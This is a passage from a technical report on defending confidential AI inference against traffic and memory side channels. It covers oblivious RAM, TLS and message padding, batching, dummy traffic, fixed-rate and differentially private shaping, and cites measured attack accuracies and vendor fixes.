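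The 10,000 groups in the law firm's index would fit in a tree with 13 levels and room for four groups at each node. Every access would read 4 × 13 = 52 groups and write 52, or 426 MB in total. A question that searches two groups would move 852 MB, about a hundred times the 8.2 MB moved without protection but still far less than the 41 GB of a full scan. The tree would also need more than three times the disk space, because many of its slots have to stay empty.

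Oblivious RAM doesn't hide the number or timing of accesses. In the earlier example, the question about a landlord's notice caused only one disk read because the other group was still in memory. To hide the number of reads, the assistant would have to fetch exactly two groups for every question, whether it needed them or not.

The slowdown matters less for a tokenizer. Hornetz and colleagues put the vocabulary of Llama 3.2 into an oblivious table from Oblivious Labs. The messaging service Signal uses similar structures to find out which of a user's contacts have accounts. Lookups took 52 to 369 times as long as in an ordinary table, but each still took only microseconds. Even at 10 microseconds each, 1,000 lookups would add a hundredth of a second to a response that takes several seconds.

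All entries in such a table must have the same size, so the longest token determines the size of every entry. The longest token in the vocabulary is 128 bytes. A limit of 32 bytes would exclude 3,976 tokens from the vocabulary, but these made up only 0.0018% of the tokens in a large sample of Wikipedia text. A limit of 8 bytes would exclude about 10% of the tokens in the sample.

Oblivious RAM makes less sense for the neurons in SparSEEty. A tree like the one above turns each access into about a hundred. If the average neuron is active for 1.5% of tokens, reading all the neurons takes only about 67 times as many reads as reading only the active ones, and this multiple shrinks as activity gets denser. Computing every neuron, as most servers already do, is therefore a better way to hide which ones are active.

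An operator may also be able to hide disk access patterns with less overhead. If the guest has enough memory, it can read the whole index in order at startup, before any user asks a question, so that later searches cause no disk reads. This protects against a host that records only the block I/O trace. But each group of passages fills 1,000 memory pages, so a host that tracks page accesses could still see which group the assistant searched.

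## Padding the size of encrypted records

Record sizes are easier to disguise than disk reads or memory accesses, because the program that writes a message can pad it with bytes that carry no information, which the receiver discards. The number of bytes to add depends on what the padding must prevent an observer from doing.

### A test for defences

Soleimani and colleagues define security through indistinguishability: an observer should be unable to tell which of two conversations produced a trace. By this standard, they found real streaming services insecure. Cryptographers usually write such a test as a game:

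1. The attacker chooses two conversations, c₀ and c₁.
2. The service picks b = 0 or b = 1 at random and carries out conversation c_b.
3. The attacker sees the encrypted trace and makes a guess, b′.

The attacker's advantage is

Adv = |2 Pr[b′ = b] − 1|

where Pr is the probability that the guess is right. Blind guessing gives an advantage of 0 and certainty gives 1. A defence passes if no attacker can get an advantage above some small limit ε.

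Passing the test as stated would require every conversation to produce the same trace, so a one-word answer would need as many bytes and as much time as an essay. A usable definition therefore specifies what may leak. Let L(c) be the permitted information about a conversation c, such as the number and timing of its messages. The attacker may then choose only pairs of conversations with L(c₀) = L(c₁), and the defence has to hide everything else. Hiding more usually means sending more bytes or making the user wait longer. Soleimani and colleagues found this trade-off in the defences they examined.

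Without padding, an attacker can tell even some of the shortest responses apart by the size of their records. In the earlier example, "Yes" produced a 205-byte record and "No" a 204-byte one, so the attacker's advantage is 1.

### Random padding

Suppose the server adds between 0 and 15 bytes to each message, with every number equally likely. "Yes" now produces a record of 205 to 220 bytes and "No" one of 204 to 219. Only a record of 204 or 220 bytes reveals the answer, and one record in 16 has either of those sizes. The advantage falls to 1/16, and the attacker's best guess is right 53% of the time.

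Longer responses get much less protection. The padding on one message has a standard deviation of

√((16² − 1) / 12) ≈ 4.6 bytes

which is about the length of a typical token. Over 100 tokens, however, the random amounts partly cancel. The observer subtracts the expected 750 bytes of padding and is left with an error of about 4.6 × √100 = 46 bytes. If the response has 450 characters, that is roughly a tenth. For 1,000 tokens and 4,500 characters, the error is about 3%.

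An observer who uses each record separately does better still. Take two responses with the same number of tokens, where every token of the second is one character longer. Each record has a 1 in 16 chance of having a size that only one of the responses could produce, so after n tokens the advantage is

1 − (15/16)ⁿ

This is 6% for one token, 48% for ten and 99.8% for a hundred. If the lengths differ by three characters at every position, it reaches 87% at ten tokens. Random padding of this size therefore fails the test for anything longer than a few words.

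The test is strict because the attacker knows both candidate responses word for word, while a real observer faces a huge number of possible responses. If token lengths take ten equally likely values, an unpadded record reveals 3.3 bits, and the padding cuts this to about 0.44 bits, which is little help in reconstructing the text. But 100 such tokens still reveal up to 44 bits, and identifying one of 50 known questions takes fewer than six. Random padding should therefore hinder the reconstruction of text more than the recognition of topics.

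Repetition weakens random padding further. If the guest sends the same response many times with fresh padding, as could happen when a service replays stored responses to common questions, the smallest record at each position approaches the true size. After 50 copies, there is a 96% chance that at least one copy of a given token had no padding.

### Fixed sizes, size classes and whole responses

A server can instead pad every message to the same size. In the Wikipedia sample from the previous section, fewer than one token in 50,000 was longer than 32 bytes, so the server could reserve 32 bytes for each token and split the rare longer token across two messages. With the 180-byte envelope from the earlier example and 22 bytes for TLS, every record would be 234 bytes long. Two responses with the same number and timing of messages would look identical. The host could still time the messages and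 count them to get the number of tokens.

The padding has to even out the whole message in bytes, including the multi-byte characters and running token counts mentioned earlier.

A server that puts several tokens into one message has to pad each message to the size of the fullest one it could send. If it only pads each token to the same size, an observer can work out the number of tokens from the message size, and that number varies with speculative decoding. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* tested this per-token padding. At a temperature of 0.3, the attacker still identified the right question out of 50 about 40% to 50% of the time with LADE and about 80% of the time with BiLD.

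As a compromise, the server might use two size classes, padding tokens of up to 8 bytes to 8 and all others to 32. About 10% of the tokens in the Wikipedia sample were longer than 8 bytes, so each record would reveal roughly 0.47 bits of information, about as much as with random padding of 0 to 15 bytes, but with slightly less traffic. Observing the same response repeatedly reveals nothing more, because it always produces the same classes. However, this also makes the pattern of long and short tokens a stable fingerprint that an attacker can match against stored traces.

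The last option is to wait for the complete response and pad it as a whole. Padding to 512, 1,024, 2,048 and so on up to 16,384 bytes gives six possible sizes, which reveal at most 2.6 bits about the entire response. The user sees no text until the response is complete, and the host can still measure how long the model took.

The following table compares the options for a response of 300 tokens and 1,350 characters.

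| Padding | Bytes sent | What the sizes and number of records still reveal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61,950 | The length of every token |
| Random, 0 to 15 bytes | about 64,200 | A blurred length for every token, and the total to within about 80 characters |
| Two classes, 8 and 32 bytes | about 63,700 | Which tokens are longer than 8 bytes |
| Fixed, 32 bytes | 70,200 | The number of tokens |
| Whole response, padded to 2,048 bytes | 2,250 | That the response has between 1,025 and 2,048 bytes |

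Fixed-size padding adds only 13% here because the envelope is already much larger than the token. Sending the whole response at once takes the fewest bytes, since it needs one envelope instead of 300.

### How well padding worked against one attack

*When Speculation Spills Secrets* also compared random and fixed padding. The attacker again tried to identify which of 50 medical questions a user had asked, after training on 20 traces of each question. The temperature was 0.8. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

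| Padding per message | LADE | BiLD | REST | Growth of the text sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 49.2% | 100% | None |
| Random, up to 6 bytes | 25.6% | 26.8% | 90.4% | 1.5 to 1.9 times |
| Random, up to 12 bytes | 13.6% | 11.6% | 75.6% | 2 to 2.8 times |
| Random, up to 24 bytes | 8.4% | 5.2% | 48% | 3.1 to 4.6 times |
| Random, up to 48 bytes | 3.6% | 4.8% | 27.2% | 5.1 to 8.2 times |
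| Fixed, 1,024 bytes | 3.2% | 2% | 2% | About 230 times |

Random padding of up to 48 bytes nearly stopped the attack on LADE and BiLD. It was much less effective for REST, which drafts tokens from a store of earlier conversations. REST's guesses are correct more often and follow a more stable pattern, so its message sizes remain recognizable despite the padding. But when the attacker had trained on differently worded questions, the same padding cut the attack's accuracy on REST from 40% to 8.4%.

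The study concludes that random padding is the better trade-off because fixed padding multiplies the text by 230. That figure overstates the overhead because it leaves out the envelope and compares 1,024 bytes with an average of about 4.5 bytes of text per message. With a 180-byte envelope, the record would grow from about 207 to 1,226 bytes, or to about six times its original size. The study uses 1,024 bytes to allow for systems that produce up to 128 tokens in one round, and it describes the resulting overhead as a worst case. A server that never sends more than four tokens at once could pad the text to 128 bytes, making each record 330 bytes.

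The low accuracy under random padding may also be partly due to the small training set. A host that runs its own copy of the model could collect thousands of padded traces per question to train on and reach higher accuracy despite the noise, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### Where the padding goes

A server can put the padding in the message as an extra field that the user's software ignores. In Cloudflare's example, a response arrives as a series of small JSON objects, each containing a token and a padding field called "p". The token " southern" comes with 2 characters of padding and " a" with 29, so the shorter token produces the longer message. Cloudflare chose a separate field over adding spaces to the token so that existing client programs would work unchanged.

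The sender can also add padding in TLS 1.3 itself, by putting any number of zero bytes after the message and its content-type byte before encrypting, up to the maximum record size. The receiver decrypts the record and removes zeros from the end until it reaches a nonzero byte, which is the content type. The content type is never zero in a valid record, so the receiver can't mistake it for padding. A message of n bytes with p bytes of padding becomes a record of n + p + 22 bytes. With 27 bytes of padding, the 185-byte message for the token " rash" in the earlier example becomes a 234-byte record.

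Every TLS 1.3 receiver has to accept this padding, so the user's software needs no change. OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library, can pad records to a multiple of a size the operator chooses. Padding to a multiple of 256 bytes would make all the single-token messages in the example the same size.

The two methods behave differently when something else handles the stream:

| Situation | Extra field in the message | TLS record padding |
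|---|---|---|
| A gateway decrypts the stream and encrypts it again | The padding survives if the gateway passes the field on | The gateway's TLS software removes the padding and has to add its own |
| The server compresses the stream | Compression can shrink the padding, especially predictable text such as "abcdef" | The padding stays, because TLS adds it after compression |
| The service puts several messages into one record | The padding of all the messages adds up | TLS pads the combined record once |

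With either method, the guest has to add the padding before it encrypts the record. TLS 1.3 authenticates the length in the record's header together with the contents, so the receiver rejects a record that anyone lengthens afterwards. A program outside the guest could wrap the record in another encrypted connection, but the host has already read the original length in the bounce buffer. The guest must also choose random lengths with a generator that the host cannot predict, or the host could subtract the padding.

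This rules out Cloudflare's AI Gateway for confidential guests. The gateway sits between users and AI companies and pads the streams that pass through it, even if the AI company doesn't. This protects traffic between the gateway and the user from an eavesdropper near the user. But a guest behind the gateway would still send unpadded records through the host, and the gateway would have to decrypt them.

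Uploads need padding too, because a conversation's next upload often contains the previous response without its padding (see the section on request sizes). The guest cannot add this padding because the user's device encrypts the upload, so the operator has to supply client software that pads what it sends.

### What AI companies have deployed

The fixes of 2025 followed warnings that McDonald and Bar Or began sending to companies in June.

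| Service | Date of the fix | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare Workers AI and AI Gateway | March 2024 | A field "p" of random length |
| OpenAI | August 2025 | A field "obfuscation" |
| xAI | August 2025 | Not described in Microsoft's announcement |
| Mistral | September 2025 | A field "p" |
| Microsoft Azure | October 2025 | A field "obfuscation", modelled on OpenAI's |

Microsoft describes OpenAI's field as random text of variable length. According to *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, a page of OpenAI's Java library documentation, the field is there to "normalize payload sizes", which suggests equal sizes rather than random ones. OpenAI's API behaved that way in November 2025. In one GPT-5 response, each token and its random padding added up to 12 characters, counting the backslashes that JSON puts before quotation marks. The token "J" came with 11 characters of padding, "author"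 with 6 and "Adventure" with 3. In a GPT-4o mini response, the total was 11.

That is fixed-size padding, at least for short tokens, and it protects against the averaging described above. Neither response contained a token too long for the scheme, so it is unclear whether long tokens produce larger messages. Each token still arrived in its own message, which exposes the number and timing of the tokens.

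OpenAI adds the field by default but lets developers switch it off to save bandwidth if they trust the network between their program and the API. A developer who runs that program in a confidential guest should leave it on, because the host is part of that network.

McDonald and Bar Or report that some other companies declined to make changes, for various reasons, and that several never answered despite repeated messages. They don't name these companies or give their reasons. Microsoft rated the problem as moderately severe.

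### How much risk remains

McDonald and Bar Or tested Azure's fix on GPT-4o mini. They collected new traces in parallel, with and without the padding, and trained a LightGBM classifier on sizes and timing to detect questions about money laundering. With the padding, the median AUPRC over five trials fell from 97.5% to 92.9%.

The classifier still worked well, although the gap between its score and a perfect one nearly tripled. McDonald and Bar Or suggest that the classifier used timing and the cumulative sizes that remain visible despite the padding. Timing alone had been fairly informative for this model in their main experiment, where the best score without any sizes was 81.8%.

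The unpadded score of 97.5% was well above the 91.3% that the same kind of classifier reached on the same model in the main experiment, also without padding. The two experiments used different recordings and possibly a different mix of topics, which affects AUPRC. Since the padded and unpadded traces were collected in parallel, the drop in score with padding is probably real, but its size could differ on another day or with another model.

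McDonald and Bar Or judge that after the fix the attack likely no longer poses a practical risk "under current attack techniques", but that better methods could change this. Microsoft's announcement omits "likely". *NetEcho*, by contrast, calls existing countermeasures ineffective in practice.

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study examined. Microsoft's judgement concerns a service that pads every message. *NetEcho*'s main objection is that such padding is rare, because developers would have to change how their applications stream text. It tested its attack only on deployments without full protection. It also lists OpenAI's API as unpadded, which contradicts OpenAI's documentation. *NetEcho* appeared in October 2025 but may have used traffic recorded before the August fix. Neither study shows how the full *NetEcho* attack would perform against a stream of equal-sized messages.

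How much a score near 93% matters depends on who is watching the traffic. McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to rare topics only for services without padding, but one of those services, GPT-4o mini on Azure, allows a rough comparison because its best score in the main experiment was 93.4%. With 10,000 unrelated conversations for every relevant one, only 1.5% of alarms would be correct at 20% recall. If a padded service with a similar score behaves similarly, an internet provider searching a popular chatbot's traffic would find that nearly all its alarms were false, and Microsoft's conclusion is reasonable.

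That result is less reassuring when the observer is the host of a specialised service. The 1.5% precision corresponds to a false-positive rate of about 0.13%. At the same rate, about 89% of alarms were correct in the earlier law-firm example. The host also records cleaner timings than the cloud machines that captured the Azure traffic from the client's end, and padding does not alter timing.

### Do self-hosted servers pad by default?

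The companies' fixes apply only to their own services. An operator who runs an open model in a confidential guest depends on the inference server to pad the records, and the available evidence suggests that common servers don't.

Most of these servers copy the format of OpenAI's API so that existing programs can work with them, but they don't necessarily copy its padding. Broadcom's *StreamOptions*, the documentation for streaming in its VMware Private AI Service, lists only one option, which adds a count of the tokens used, and no setting for padding. *async-openai 0.36.0*, a Rust library, includes a test that checks that it omits OpenAI's padding option unless a developer sets it. A comment in the code explains that some compatible servers, such as Nvidia's NIM, reject requests with unrecognized fields.

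A server could pad its messages without offering an option for it, so neither example is conclusive. For vLLM, attacks provide evidence that messages are not padded to a fixed size. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* describes an attack on a remote vLLM server that relied on differences in packet size, which such padding would have hidden. The researchers had modified the server for a comparison with timing attacks, but the change put tokens in separate packets and did not affect padding.

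An operator can check in a few minutes whether a particular version adds padding. The decrypted stream shows whether each message contains a field such as "obfuscation" or "p". If it doesn't, the TLS software may still add padding, so the operator can compare the lengths of the encrypted records for a short token and a long one. If the records differ in length by exactly as much as the tokens do, the server isn't padding them. The operator can then turn on record padding in the TLS library if the TLS connection ends inside the guest.

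## Batching, dummy traffic and fixed-rate sending

Padding can make every record the same size, but the host can still count and time the records. To hide their count and timing, a server has to change when it sends. It can send tokens in groups, add dummy messages that carry no content, or send on a fixed schedule whatever the model is doing.

### What a group of five tokens reveals

Suppose a server collects five tokens before it sends a message. The sentence "I have a rash." has tokens of 1, 5, 2, 5 and 1 characters. With the 180-byte envelope and 22 bytes for TLS from the earlier examples, the server sends them in one 216-byte record, so an observer learns that the five tokens total 14 characters. Five tokens of one to ten characters can add up to 14 in 715 ways.

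If all ten lengths are equally likely, five separate records reveal 16.6 bits of information and one combined record reveals about 4.7. But a 400-token response sent in 80 groups still reveals up to about 380 bits, far more than an attacker needs to tell 50 known questions apart. Like random padding, batching should make it harder to reconstruct text than to recognize topics. The number of records also reveals the number of tokens to within five.

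Sending tokens in groups of five makes the timing coarser. At 20 milliseconds per token, the observer sees one gap of 100 milliseconds instead of five shorter ones, and can't tell which of the five tokens was slow. But the first token of each group has to wait 80 milliseconds for the other four. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* recommends grouping the tokens from several rounds of speculative decoding, and notes that the delay grows in proportion to the number of rounds. According to *NetEcho*, services keep their groups small because large chunks of text spoil the experience for users.

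A server can also group output by time and send whatever is ready every 100 milliseconds. The gaps between records are then constant, but the size of each record shows how much the model has just produced, so this only works with padding.

### Tests of batching

McDonald and Bar Or simulated batching on traffic they had already recorded. They merged records that had arrived at the same moment, then combined each group of five resulting records into one, adding up their sizes and time gaps. Groups of five removed most of the risk for most of the models they tested. GPT-4o mini was the exception, with the AUPRC falling only from 98.2% to 94.8%, and they could not explain why.

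Part of the reason may be that the simulation added up the sizes of whole records, including their envelopes, whereas a real server would write one envelope per group. If two records had arrived together, the combined record contained an extra envelope, and its size showed that the server had sent two tokens at once. Nobody seems to have checked whether this happened often enough to matter.

Results from services that already grouped their tokens are less encouraging than those from the simulation. Claude 3 Haiku sent about six tokens per message, and the best classifier still scored 91.2%. The same kind of classifier scored about 80% with either sizes or timing alone, so each contained information the other lacked. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent about 18 tokens per message and scored 84.0%. McDonald and Bar Or advise testing each service separately.

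### Dummy messages

A dummy message carries no text, and the user's software discards it. Encryption hides which messages are real. McDonald and Bar Or prefer dummy messages to fixed timing because dummies still let real tokens leave immediately.

They simulated this defence too, inserting roughly two dummies for every real message at random times, with sizes drawn from a bell curve fitted to the real ones. This typically doubled or tripled the traffic. On GPT-4o mini, the AUPRC fell from 98.1% to 93.3%. Results for other models varied widely:

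| Model | Sizes alone, before and after | Timing alone, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 98.2% → 93.8% | 79.6% → 75.9% |
| Mistral Large | 95.3% → 88.6% | 64.4% → 64.6% |
| Grok 3 mini | 90.0% → 72.1% | 70.4% → 66.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 on Azure | 87.8% → 70.8% | 63.7% → 60.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 81.0% → 81.7% | 82.2% → 81.7% |

The dummy traffic did little to protect against timing attacks, probably because the real tokens still arrived at their original intervals and long responses still took longer than short ones.

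Dummy packets also have to look real after they leave the server. Sabzi, Vora and colleagues (2023) point out that the receiver does not acknowledge QUIC's built-in padding when it arrives alone, so an observer could identify such dummies by the missing replies. Their system for disguising traffic, NetShaper, therefore sends its dummy bytes as ordinary data.

Researchers have studied dummy traffic for longer on Tor. *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (Liu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) measured how well FRONT, a defence that adds dummy packets, hides which of 95 websites a user is visiting. FRONT added 41% more packets and cut the main leak, from packet directions, by 63%, from 0.637 to 0.236 bits, but the additional leak from timing stayed at about 0.02 bits. These figures come from coarse summaries of each trace. Hiding packet directions may also matter less for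 an AI service, because a streamed response flows almost entirely in one direction.

McDonald and Bar Or ran their tests with the classifiers and streams of 2025, and there seems to be no later test of batching or dummy traffic on AI responses. Pouryousef and colleagues discuss both in their September 2026 benchmark but test neither. Their results show why hiding one feature achieves little. Their classifier identified the model 95.7% of the time with all features and 95.8% without packet sizes, because other features carried the same information. Without the burst features, the most informative group, it was still right 86.3% of the time.

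### Sending at a fixed rate

Suppose a server answers every request by sending one 512-byte record, here called a frame, every 100 milliseconds for 30 seconds. The model starts writing after 0.4 seconds and produces 50 tokens a second, so it finishes a 400-token response after 8.4 seconds.

| Time after the request | Frames | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 seconds | 4 | Nothing |
| 0.4 to 8.4 seconds | 80 | Five tokens each |
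| 8.4 to 30 seconds | 216 | Nothing |

The server sends 300 × 512 = 153,600 bytes, or about 154 kB. Without shaping, 400 single-token records would take about 83 kB, most of which is envelopes, so the fixed rate less than doubles the traffic. A token waits up to 100 milliseconds for the next frame, and 50 on average. Each frame has room for 310 bytes of text, or nine tokens of 32 bytes. If speculative decoding produces more text at once than fits in a frame, the rest waits for the next one.

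The host sees the same 300 frames for every response that finishes within 30 seconds. It learns that someone made a request and which duration class the response falls in. If the server extends longer responses to 60 or 120 seconds, there are three classes, which reveal at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. The server must keep sending empty frames after the last token. If it stopped there, it would send 84 frames and reveal the length of the response to within about five tokens.

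The timing of the user's next prompt can also reveal the response's length. If the prompt arrives after 12 seconds, the first response had probably finished by then. To prevent this, the user's device would have to hold the prompt until the 30 seconds are over or send frames on its own schedule. To hide even the fact that someone made a request, the device and the server would have to send each other frames all day. That takes 5,120 bytes a second, or 442 MB a day, in each direction for every user, which an office connection can carry more easily than a phone.

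Random delays look like a cheaper way to blur timing, but an attacker can average them out. Sun and Xiao proved a limit for their cache attack, in which the attacker compares the earliest responses in two groups of k requests. If a cache hit makes a difference of s milliseconds and the service adds independent, exponentially distributed delays averaging μ milliseconds, the attacker's advantage is at least

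1 − e^(−ks/2μ)

when the server adds almost no noise of its own. With 16 requests in each group, delays averaging 200 milliseconds fail to hide a difference of 20 milliseconds: the advantage is at least 55%. A fixed schedule doesn't have this weakness as long as the frames leave at times that do not depend on the model.

### Differentially private shaping

A fixed rate has to allow for the busiest moment, which is wasteful when traffic comes in large bursts, as video does. Sabzi and colleagues instead let the amount of data follow the traffic, with random noise added. NetShaper works in three steps:

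1. Outgoing data waits in a queue.
2. At fixed intervals, the shaper counts the bytes in the queue and adds a random number, positive or negative, drawn from a bell curve.
3. It sends exactly the resulting number of bytes, or none if the result is negative. It makes up any shortfall with dummy bytes and leaves any excess in the queue.

If 1,000 bytes are waiting and the random number is +300, the shaper sends 1,300 bytes, including 300 dummy bytes. If the number is −200, it sends 800 bytes and holds the other 200 for later.

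The noise provides differential privacy, a guarantee that researchers first developed for databases. Take two streams S and S′ whose data volumes differ by at most Δ bytes in any window of a chosen length. For any set R of traces that the observer might see,

Pr[trace of S is in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[trace of S′ is in R] + δ

where δ is tiny, for example one in a million. With ε = 1 and δ ignored, no trace is more than 2.7 times as likely under one stream as under the other. An observer who considered the two equally likely beforehand can become at most 73% sure. This holds for every possible classifier, whatever else the observer knows about the streams.

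The guarantee weakens as a stream gets longer, because every interval reveals a little more. With ε = 1 for five seconds of video, Sabzi and colleagues calculate an ε of 8.92 for five minutes and 38.8 for an hour. Even 8.92 is a very weak guarantee, because a trace could be about 7,500 times as likely under one stream as under another.

Sabzi and colleagues' own classifier recognised more than 99% of traces from 40 unprotected videos, but NetShaper defeated it at values of ε up to about 1,000. They say that even 200 is too large for a meaningful guarantee, so the weakest settings that stopped this classifier might not stop a better one. Fixed-rate sending reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2.5%, the same as guessing. It also added about a thousand times as much extra traffic as NetShaper, because it had to send constantly at a rate that could serve 1,000 clients.

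That saving doesn't carry over to a single stream of text. The bell curve needs a standard deviation of

σ = (Δ / ε) × √(2 ln(1.25 / δ))

A model that writes 50 tokens a second produces about 225 bytes of text a second, so Δ must be about 225 bytes to hide whether the model is writing. With ε = 1 per interval and δ at one in a million, σ is about 1,190 bytes. The shaper would then send about 490 bytes per interval on average, nearly as much as the 512-byte frame but with a weaker guarantee. It would also delay text in about half of the intervals.

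When many people share a connection, each stream needs less noise, because the total doesn't grow with the number of streams. Twelve lawyers in one office could share a single shaped connection to their guest, but users at separate addresses would each need their own.

### The theoretical price of hiding traffic

Two theory papers from 2026 address how much delay or extra traffic a defence needs. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (Liu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) proves that some information leaks whenever a defence changes the traffic too little. For example, if responses on one subject take 6 seconds on average and responses on another take 10, a defence that changes each average by at most 1 second leaves them at least 2 seconds apart, and an observer who measures durations learns something about the subject.

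To close the gap, the server has to make the short responses appear to take 4 seconds longer. It can't shorten the long ones because it can't send a token before generating it. *Isonomy* also bases its definition of security on this limit. Similarly, the server can add dummy bytes to make a response larger, but it can't leave out text to make one smaller.

The theorem assumes that the observer's measurement preserves a fixed share of the difference, and that small changes in traffic cause only small changes in the measured quantity. Most importantly, it assumes that the defence stays below the threshold at which the averages could become equal. Fixed-rate sending can exceed that threshold, so the paper's title overstates what the proof shows. Liu and colleagues cite overhead figures for two fixed-rate defences on Tor: BuFLO needs over 100% more bandwidth, while Tamaraw needs 135% more and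 increases delay by 78%.

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rate-Distortion Function for Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Defense*, calculate the lowest possible leakage for a given limit on how much the defence changes the traffic on average. Each equal increase in the limit reduces leakage by less than the one before, and leakage reaches zero at a finite limit.

For two equally likely kinds of response, that budget is typically half the distance between them. If one kind has 20-millisecond gaps between tokens and the other has 30-millisecond gaps, the distance is 10 milliseconds and the budget is 5 milliseconds per gap, averaged over both kinds. A server can only add delay, so it has to add all 10 milliseconds to each gap in the faster kind, which makes a 400-token response 4 seconds longer.

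This result assumes that each observation has its own independent label and that the defence has no memory. These assumptions fit a conversation poorly, because its subject stays the same for hundreds of tokens. The researchers tested the theory on gaps between packets for five pairs of Tor websites, chosen because their gaps differed most. FRONT used 89% of the budget that could have eliminated this leak, but leaked 0.028 bits more than necessary at that budget. Neither paper tested AI traffic.

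Small leaks can add up over many responses. According to the inevitability paper, a leak of 0.1 bits limits an attacker to about 68% accuracy on a question with two equally likely answers. Identifying one of 50 equally likely subjects takes 5.6 bits, so at 0.1 bits per response the host would need at least 56 responses on the same subject. A host that watches a guest for weeks may well collect that many.

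### When the host controls the clock

Sabzi and colleagues put their shaper in a separate machine at the edge of a private network and assume that nobody can watch the traffic before it gets there. The host of a confidential guest can watch the guest's traffic before it reaches such a machine, so shaping, like padding, has to happen inside the guest. There, the shaper depends on the host for processor time and for the timer that wakes it.

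No published study seems to have tested a shaper under these conditions, so this paragraph is inference. Suppose the shaper competes with the model for the guest's processors, and frames leave 0.5 milliseconds late on average while the model is writing. If the delay of a single frame typically varies by 1 millisecond, the host needs (3 × 1 / 0.5)² = 36 frames to detect the difference, according to the averaging formula from the section on timing. In the example, the model writes for 80 frames, so the host could see roughly when the response ended, even though 216 identical frames followed.

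NetShaper reduces this problem by allotting a fixed 6 milliseconds to prepare the data and 1 millisecond to hand it over. If either step finishes early, the program waits. Its main parts also run on separate processor cores. Sabzi and colleagues acknowledge that a step that overruns breaks the guarantee, but they consider this hard to exploit. They assume an attacker on the network, whereas a host can cause overruns at any point by withholding processor time. Reserving a virtual processor for the shaper helps only while the host runs that processor.

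The guest's reaction to a delay could leak information, even though the delay alone reveals nothing. If the host pauses the whole guest for 300 milliseconds, it already knows that three frames will be late. But if the shaper catches up on missed frames only when tokens are waiting, the host learns whether the model was generating text. The shaper should do the same thing whether its queue is full or empty, and prepare each frame well in advance.

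**The host could also estimate a response's length by slowing the model and watching which duration class the response falls into.** At a quarter of normal speed, a response that normally takes 6 seconds takes 24 and stays in the 30-second class, while one that normally takes 9 seconds takes 36 and moves to the 60-second class. The host learns whether the response would normally take more or less than 7.5 seconds. It could narrow the length down further by choosing other speeds for similar requests. A guest that notices lost time could refuse to extend the response, but it would then also cut off users whenever the machine was merely busy.

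Traffic shaping covers only the network. When the model finishes and the guest has nothing else to do, its processors normally become idle and return control to the host. The host can then see 8.4 seconds of work followed by a pause, even if the frames are perfectly regular.

### Other ways to arrange the sending

A separate trusted device could send frames on schedule even while the host pauses the guest. For example, a network card that the guest has verified could receive tokens over an encrypted link and send frames by its own clock. This design needs TDISP hardware, adds a device that users have to trust, and may still let the host measure how much data crosses the link. A server in the law firm's office wouldn't work as the sender, because the traffic would pass through the host on its way there.

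The user's device could set the timing instead by sending a small request of fixed size every 100 milliseconds, and the guest would answer each with one frame. The host doesn't control the device's clock, but it could still measure whether the guest answers more slowly while the model is busy. The requests also add upload traffic.

Sending the whole padded response at once would take 2,250 bytes in this example instead of 154 kB. The host would also see one departure time instead of 300, so it would have little to average. But to hide the duration, the guest would have to hold the response until the end of its 30-second class. The user would wait 30 seconds for text that could have started to appear in half a second. That delay may suit a program that summarises documents overnight, but few people would accept it in a chatbot.

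Constant load would also hide the pauses in the model's work. The guest could always generate 16 responses at a time, filling empty slots with dummy requests. If each slot lasts 10 seconds and their starts are evenly spaced, a new slot opens about every 0.6 seconds, which is the longest a real prompt would wait unless several arrive together. A response that takes longer than 10 seconds would use several slots in a row.

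Constant load uses a lot of computing time. If the law firm makes 300 requests a day and each takes 8 seconds, the model needs 40 minutes a day to handle them one after another. Keeping even one place occupied around the clock takes 36 times as long. The firm already pays for its rented machine while it is idle, so its bill might rise by a much smaller factor, but a shared service would lose capacity that other customers could have used.

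The dummy requests would also have to resemble real ones in their disk reads and GPU transfers, and users' devices would have to send matching dummy uploads. Even then, a host that can read prompts from memory accesses would recover the dummy prompts too, and could probably tell them from the real ones.
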